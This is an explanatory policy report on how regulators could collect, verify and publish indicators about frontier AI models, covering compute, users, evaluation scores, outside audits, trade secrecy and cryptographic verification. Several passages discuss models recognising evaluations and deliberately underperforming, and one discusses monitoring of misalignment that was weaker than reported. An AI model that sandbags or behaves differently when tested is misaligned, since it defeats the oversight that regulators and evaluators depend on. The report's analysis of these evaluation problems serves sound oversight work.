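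A developer can also mislead by choosing which of its genuine results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, then on a test of 100 questions the best would score about 70% and the worst about 50% by luck alone.

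The developer could advertise the 70% and report the 50% to a regulator asking about dangerous abilities. This is easier than window-dressing is for a bank, which has to turn away business to look smaller. A developer can lower a score by giving the model a poor prompt or a small budget. A rule requiring developers to register each test before running it, and to report every run, would make it harder to choose which score to report. It would not stop a developer from setting up a test poorly, so the form also has to include the prompts, tools and budget.

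### Models that can recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a bank's derivatives don't change when a supervisor counts them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. The models in that study are now well behind the frontier. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

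Low scores are less reliable than high ones. A model that breaks into a well-protected test network has the ability to do so, provided the solution didn't leak. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and underperformed. This is a problem for a regulator that uses scores to decide on designation, because its main concern is models that score too low.

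### A test has a ceiling

Even a secret, carefully run test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had revised the tier between the two scores, so they don't come from exactly the same test, but the revision can't plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

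The test remained useful for ranking models for 14 months. A regulator that had included it in a yearly template in 2025 could have used it to rank models for one round, perhaps two. Above 97%, a better model can gain only a question or two, and that gain may come from luck or an error in the answer key.

The Basel Committee has changed its list of indicators far less often. It published its method in 2011 and revised it in 2013 and 2018, and most of today's 13 indicators date from the first version. Amounts in euros have no maximum, and because the Committee scores each bank by its share of the total, industry-wide growth doesn't push every bank to the top of the scale.

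Researchers have tried to build something similar for AI by combining many tests into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a new test can replace a saturated one on the same scale. The result depends on how the analyst builds the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the index to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier pace. METR's main estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. An index like this is good for following a trend, but uncertainty of that size would cause repeated disputes if extra obligations began at a single value.

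### Running the test again

A second tester can check a score by repeating the test, but has to allow for chance. Suppose a government institute writes 200 new questions of the same difficulty for the fictional model and gets 56% instead of the developer's 62%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. If both had used 2,000 questions, it would almost never do so, and the institute could start checking whether questions had leaked or the set-ups differed. But long tests with tools can be expensive, so testers often use only a few dozen tasks.

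The institute also needs to know that it is testing the right model. The developer usually supplies access, and could supply an earlier version or leave some safeguards on. This problem doesn't arise with public weights, because anyone can download them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded and tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment, and a minister told Parliament on 3 December 2026 that it continues to do so (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). But companies take part voluntarily. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The institute could not compel the company to submit it, whereas a bank must let its supervisor review its data.

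Later that month, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In the EU, the Commission can already test a model without the developer's consent.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

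An outside evaluator working inside a company can see what rerunning an evaluation would not reveal, such as unreleased models and test results the developer chose not to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's closer reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how much the findings can depend on access.

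For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrow access and worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts. The review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

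The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with the overall conclusion and still trusted the monitoring too much.

METR had much wider access for the November work. Bot Mutiny reported that its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training compute, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

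METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration.

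Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

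A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's August claims with the company's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Part of the disagreement was over one figure, the factor by which AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of the August report in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If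 Anthropic had rounded that factor to two significant figures, as the Commission asks developers to do with training compute, it would have reported 2.0.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

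### How much assurance an audit gives

METR's October and November reviews concerned the same August report, but they don't deserve the same confidence. Accountants similarly distinguish a review with "limited assurance", in which they report only that they noticed nothing wrong, from a full audit, which requires much more testing and ends in a positive opinion.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants a similar scale for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels. The first is close to today's better outside evaluations, which are time-limited and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more internal information and examine the company as well as its models. The higher levels move towards continuous checking that would hold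 up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and the fourth would be strong enough to support a treaty between governments. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Printing the level of checking beside each score would help regulators, because a 62% tested by the developer is different evidence from a 62% repeated by an auditor who chose the model version. The top two levels need methods that nobody has yet made work at full scale, so for now the levels mostly describe how far a check went.

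It also matters who can end the audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators inside AI companies with the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point is the strongest, because it would still apply to an evaluator with ample staff and no social ties to the industry. METR's findings in November were unflattering to Anthropic, which suggests that its judgement was independent, but Anthropic can still refuse another evaluation, while a bank cannot refuse its supervisor.

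### Why developers withhold results

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

The danger from malicious actors depends on how much detail is published with the score. An attacker learns very little from the fictional model's 62% on a virus test. The questions and answers might contain usable instructions, and a breakdown by topic would show which parts of a plan the model could help with. In a cyber test, a transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for the next model. These are good reasons to withhold test material, but they don't justify withholding the total score or a description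 of the set-up.

Anthropic seems to have withheld more information for commercial reasons than for safety reasons. METR's (2026) March review of the company's sabotage risk report listed five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. It said the November cuts removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. That could also be a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

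METR has not objected to redaction in principle. In October 2025, it judged that Anthropic's published reasons justified, on balance, the redactions to an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2025).

Secrets are also harder to protect once an outside evaluator has them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models by codenames, but it still disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

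Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and scientists outside the companies can't help set standards for practices they know nothing about. Publication also exposes weak evaluators, because nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if the evaluator releases only a verdict. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR did not release its own prompts when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

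Other critics want the evidence to go to public authorities. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the November report at all, but suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full version on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

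The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. Banks already follow this principle, since their supervisors see the workbook lines and comments that the public doesn't. Byrne gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a confidential copy.

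## Publishing indicators without exposing trade secrets

Developers that don't want to publish a figure often call it a trade secret. The law gives them much less protection against having to disclose the figure to a regulator than against having it published.

### What counts as a trade secret

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or be able to get it easily. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

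The training compute of the fictional 400-billion-parameter model, 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, could qualify as a trade secret if the developer limits who knows it. Commercial value is the hardest condition to meet, because the total alone doesn't show a rival how to copy the model. User totals the developer has announced and test scores it has advertised are no longer secret, although the test questions may still qualify.

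A company must also be able to specify exactly what its secret is. Margoni and King (2026) report in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that courts across the EU routinely reject claims that "all company information" is secret. They doubt that a large collection of public web pages would often qualify as a trade secret, but a developer's instructions for choosing the pages might, as might a private set of annotated medical images.

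The United States defines trade secrets similarly, and companies read the definition broadly. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, counts compute, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability as trade secrets. Usually nobody tests such a claim until it reaches a court, so a company has an incentive to treat anything arguable as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned of the same habit in Europe, where exaggerated secrecy claims can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties.

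### What regulators have to keep confidential

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain in their work. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Recital 167 links this confidentiality to trustful cooperation between the authorities.

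Under these limits, the Commission would need a reason for every field in a common template. The deletion rule would also make yearly returns harder to check, because a reviewer needs last year's figure to spot a suspicious change. The Commission could address this by stating at the outset that comparison over time is one of the purposes of collecting the figures.

Article 78 restricts what authorities pass on. As Margoni and King point out, developers must still give information to the AI Office and publish what EU law requires. They also want an authority, not the developer, to decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified. They take this approach from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit firm argued that explaining the check would reveal trade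 secrets. The court held that the firm had to show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which would then weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. The case concerned personal data, so it isn't settled whether the ruling extends to AI models.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. A developer's compute total would probably qualify for the exemption.

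Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act also protects banks. It covers reports that agencies prepare or use when they examine financial institutions, whether or not the reports contain trade secrets. AI developers have no equivalent protection. The Federal Reserve publishes most of the FR Y-15 despite the exemption, because an agency can choose to design a form for publication.

It is best for a regulator to decide whether it will publish figures before it collects them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. Monsanto had supplied some of its data under a promise of secrecy, and the court held that publishing that data would take the company's property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The court allowed the agency to publish data that Monsanto supplied later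 without such a promise. Hattingh notes that in 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though no one had promised them secrecy, because American law had traditionally let the companies keep the lists private. A regulator that collects compute figures in confidence may therefore have to pay compensation if it later publishes them.

### Ranges, yes-or-no statements and delay

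A rival that needed 12.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the fictional model's test scores could tell from the exact total that the developer's methods were twice as efficient. If the developer published only a range of 5–10 × 10^25 FLOP, the rival could tell only that those methods were between about 1.2 and 2.5 times as efficient. This estimate would still be useful, but much less so for deciding where to spend a research budget.

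A published range reveals the most when the underlying figure moves into a new range. If the developer trains the model further and its entry changes from 5–10 × 10^25 to 10–20 × 10^25, readers learn that the total has just passed 10 × 10^25. The regulator can make the timing of that change less revealing by updating entries only at fixed intervals.

Stating only whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP reveals even less. It tells readers which models the EU presumes to have systemic risk, but it groups a model just over the threshold with one that used ten times as much compute. The FSB's buckets for banks are a compromise, with enough levels to show roughly how important each bank is.

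Publishing after a delay works for information that becomes less sensitive with age. The Federal Reserve names the banks that borrow from its discount window, a lending facility for banks short of cash, about two years after the loan. Naming them at once could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Similarly, a rival would learn little about a developer's current methods from a two-year-old compute total, but the public would also learn little about current models. Delay also doesn't make all information safe to publish. For example, the answers to a test about dangerous viruses would be just as useful to an attacker two years later.

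### Redaction with reasons

As enacted, California's SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

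A reader can therefore see that something is missing, but nobody routinely checks the reason. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer over a document that doesn't comply, but must first suspect that a redaction is unjustified, and the published version may contain little evidence of that. Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings raised a similar problem.

Shortly before the governor signed SB 53, Hattingh proposed two changes to bills of this kind. The first would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. The second would require developers to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the developer. SB 53 as enacted includes neither. The review would be easier to apply to figures than the bar on withholding, because an official can see at once whether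 a redacted line contains a compute total or an embarrassing test result.

### The public summary of training data

In July 2025 the European Commission introduced a mandatory template for the summary of training content that developers must publish, and it tried to design the template to avoid exposing trade secrets. Developers report the size of their text data in one of three ranges: below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. The fictional model's 26 trillion tokens would appear only as "more than 10 trillion".

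For data collected from the web, the developer lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires more detail about public datasets than about private ones, which developers can mostly describe in general terms.

Developers worried that disclosure rules would reveal too much, while rights holders wanted them to go further. When Google agreed to sign the code of practice in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back the development of models in Europe, though it was referring to the Act and the code as a whole. That month, a coalition of about 40 organisations representing writers, musicians, publishers and other rights holders called the template, the code and the Commission's guidelines a missed opportunity to protect their work.

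Margoni and King mostly side with the rights holders. They argue that the template leaves too many choices to developers, relies on prose descriptions and makes individual datasets hard to identify. They also consider the risk to trade secrets small. Developers have to name their sources but don't have to disclose how they selected them, and many methods could produce a similar list.

Their second argument is convincing for a list of well-known sources, but less so for a small dataset that a rival hadn't thought of using. Rights holders also object partly to the form of the answer, because a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used one particular book can't learn that from a range or a list of the largest domains. Compute and user numbers are easier to publish roughly, because readers can still learn the main thing they want to know from a range such as "5–10 × 10^25 FLOP".

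### Full figures for the regulator only

California keeps three kinds of reports from the public by exempting them from its public-records law: developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally, reports of safety incidents, and employees' reports of dangers. The Office of Emergency Services may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. The office or the attorney general may pass the incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

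From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly public report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither yearly report has to cover compute, user numbers or evaluation results.

Giving everything privately to the regulator protects trade secrets well if the regulator's computers are secure, but outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is using the information. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, finds in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, while progress in public reporting is uneven.

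California's digest may also fail to keep companies anonymous. If the office reports a single theft of model weights in a year when newspapers covered one such theft, readers who saw the coverage will know which company was involved.

### Why totals protect banks better than AI developers

A total hides individual figures when many firms contribute to it and none of them dominates. At the end of 2024, the banks in the Basel Committee's main sample had total exposures of about €112 trillion. Suppose the largest bank had €7 trillion, the second largest had €6 trillion, and banks didn't publish their own figures. If the second largest tried to work out the largest bank's exposures by subtracting its own from the total, it would learn only that all the other banks had €106 trillion between them, about 15 times the largest bank's figure.

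Very few companies train the largest AI models. The American survey planned in 2024 would have covered no more than 15, and a handful of them probably account for most of the compute. With so few contributors, each one can learn a great deal about the others by subtracting its own figure from a published total.

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish the total sales of an industry with only a few large firms. Many of them use the p-per-cent rule, under which they withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p per cent. For example, a regulator applying the rule with p set at 15 might want to publish the total compute behind the newest models of four fictional developers.

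| Developer | Training compute (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Alder | 5.0 |
| Birch | 4.0 |
| Cedar | 0.3 |
| Elm | 0.2 |
| Total | 9.5 |

Birch knows its own figure, so it subtracts 4 from 9.5 and learns that Alder used at most 5.5. This is too high by 0.5, the amount that Cedar and Elm used together. The rule requires that remainder to be at least 15% of Alder's figure:

0.15 × 5 = 0.75

Since 0.5 is less than 0.75, the regulator should not publish the total. Birch's estimate would be only 10% too high.

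The test only needs to cover what Birch could learn about Alder. Cedar and Elm have less to subtract, so their estimates of Alder's figure would be much worse. Alder could work out that Birch used at most 4.5, but that is 12.5% above Birch's actual figure and less accurate than Birch's estimate of Alder's. Publishing an average instead would reveal just as much, because anyone who knows there are four developers can multiply it by four to get the total.

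The rule does not account for other information that Birch may be able to combine with the table to learn more. If all four models are on the EU's public list because of their compute, Birch knows that Cedar and Elm each used more than 10^25 FLOP, or 0.1 in the table's units. It can then subtract another 0.2 and conclude that Alder used less than 5.3, which is only 6% above the true figure.

If the regulator published the total as a range of 5–10 × 10^26, Birch could conclude only that Alder used at most 6 × 10^26, or 5.8 × 10^26 with the help of the list. The second estimate is 16% too high, so the range just passes the test. The regulator could also ask Alder for permission to publish the exact total, as statistical offices sometimes do with a dominant firm.

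Regular publication creates another way for confidential figures to leak. Suppose the regulator publishes a running total of training compute for all listed models, and it rises from 9.5 × 10^26 to 12.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter when only one model joins the list. Anyone can then work out that the new model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Ranges and totals hide a figure by making it less precise. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are ways to release an exact result while hiding the information behind it.

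A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Suppose a government institute wants to test the fictional model on 200 secret questions about dangerous viruses. It must do this without seeing the model's weights or revealing the questions to the developer.

The developer and the institute first inspect the program that will run the test. The chip loads the program, calculates its hash (a digital fingerprint), and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature and the hash to confirm that the enclave contains the agreed program. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the institute sends its encrypted questions, which only the enclave can decrypt. The program runs the test and releases only a signed score. The developer must also have committed to particular weights beforehand,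 or it could send a weaker model than the one it sells.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran language models of up to 70 billion parameters in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip. The protection usually slowed the models by less than 7%, and it barely slowed the largest one. A model with 400 billion parameters needs several chips, so the connections between the chips need protection too.

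This method is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by tapping the computer's memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Nvidia's protected mode relies on such processors. A developer that extracted a key from its own machine could sign any score it liked. The two sides should therefore run the test in a building that the developer does not control, though they would still have to trust the manufacturers.

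An enclave also hides evidence that a tester would want to see, such as the model's answers. If the institute receives only a score of 62%, it can't check whether the model misunderstood the questions or deliberately did badly. The two sides can agree to release a sample of answers, but each answer released reveals a little more about the model and the test.

### Proving a result with mathematics

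A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For the fictional model's test score, it would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The two sides agree on the questions and the scoring, and express the whole calculation as a long list of equations.
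3. The developer runs the model and keeps all the intermediate values. From these it produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy every equation and lead to a score of 62%.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the test.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system of this type for training and evaluating language models. The auditor sees the model's declared architecture, the test material, the commitment and the claimed result, but not the weights or intermediate values. The auditor relies on mathematics rather than trusting a chip manufacturer, as an enclave would require.

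Producing the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a single run took 388 seconds, though the proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, proving one run for each of 200 questions would take almost 22 hours. If the time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the same number of runs for the fictional model would take about 51 days on the same equipment, and considerably longer if the model wrote long answers.

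The same paper describes a much faster method, which takes a few milliseconds to commit to a run and about 12 milliseconds to check it, though the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. The method is faster because it checks selected paths through the model instead of every calculation, but each proof has to include the weights along those paths. Someone who collected enough proofs could gather more and more of the model. That may be acceptable when a customer is checking a public model, but much less so when a developer wants to keep its model secret.

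Other researchers have made the proofs easier to produce and check. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work, and links the layers with hashes. The proofs for a 12-layer model came to about 83 kilobytes. An auditor can save time by checking only the most important layers, but needs to check all of them for a full guarantee. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that supports DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The proof size and checking time stay constant as the model grows, although the developer's work still increases.

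These proofs protect the model better than they protect the test. Wang notes that NanoZK does not hide the prompt from the company running the model, because the company has to enter it. An institute could wait until the developer has committed to its weights before handing over the questions, so the developer couldn't train on them first, but the institute would need new questions for the next test. If both the model and the test have to stay secret, an enclave is currently the better choice.

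A proof about a single number takes much less computation. A cloud provider could sign a statement of how many chip-hours a developer used, and the developer could prove that its training compute was above 10^25 FLOP without publishing the chip-hours. The proof would still depend on the provider's honesty and an assumed utilisation rate. A regulator that is allowed to see the figure doesn't need such a proof, so the proof would be more useful to customers, the public or a foreign government.

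Neither technique solves the problem of totals with few contributors. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm could calculate their total of 9.5 × 10^26 inside an enclave without revealing their individual figures, but Birch could still subtract its own 4 × 10^26 to find the combined figure for the other three.

### What developers disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and gave them an average of 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. More than half of the questions were new and several had been made stricter, so the fall exaggerates the change in behaviour. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its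 training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) for the 2024 edition but not for the 2025 one.

| Indicator | What the 13 companies disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Two, IBM and Writer, gave the total for the final training run |
| User numbers | None gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model |
| Evaluation results | Twelve published tests of ability, but only two gave the code and prompts needed to repeat them |

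Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. They suggest that good ability scores help sell a model, while reports of risks may help someone sue the company. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A gap that wide suggests that competition doesn't force every developer to be secretive and that much of the secrecy is a choice. IBM is an imperfect example, though, because it estimated the total cost of its model at about $10 million and sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness. The companies thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it, and they probably have more to lose from disclosure.

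Companies may keep some information secret out of inertia. When the researchers sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. They are unlikely to have given up valuable trade secrets to improve their ranking. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. If a regulator relied on voluntary reporting, the companies it most needed to hear from would probably disclose the least.

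### A specimen template

The following template is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. The model is the fictional one from earlier sections, and its user figures cover only the EU.

| Indicator | Unit | Specimen entry | How the regulator checks it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the EU compute threshold | Yes or no | Yes | Compares the total below with 10^25 | Public |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | 6.2 × 10^25 | Calculates it from the chips and again from the model and its data | Regulator; the public sees 5–10 × 10^25 |
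| Chips and training time | Number of chips; days | 20,000; 90 | Compares cluster logs with the cloud provider's bill | Regulator |
| Parameters used per token | Number | 400 billion | Inspects the model's records | Regulator |
| Active chatbot accounts | Monthly average over six months | 24 million | Compares server logs with outside estimates of traffic | Public |
| People using the model through any product | Monthly average over six months | 54 million (estimated) | Collects figures from firms that build on the model and surveys users for overlap | Public |
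| Business users | Number | 14,000 | Checks VAT numbers and cloud providers' records | Regulator; the public sees "10,000 or more" |
| Virus test, safeguards off | Percentage correct, with margin of error | 62%, plus or minus 7 points | Has an institute repeat the test with new questions | Public, with a description of the set-up |
| Virus test questions and answers | Text | 200 questions | Has experts review a sample | Regulator and testers |

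The developer would mark any missing entry as unknown, not applicable or withheld, and the regulator would publish the mark. To withhold a public entry, a developer would have to give its reasons, and the regulator would decide, much as Hattingh and Margoni and King propose. The last column would be part of the form from the start, so no developer could later claim that it had supplied a public figure expecting it to stay secret.

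The regulator keeps the number of chips and the training time confidential because a rival could use them to narrow the published compute range. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, the chips would have performed between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. By combining this estimate with the published range, the rival could infer that the true figure probably lies between 5 and 7.8 × 10^25.
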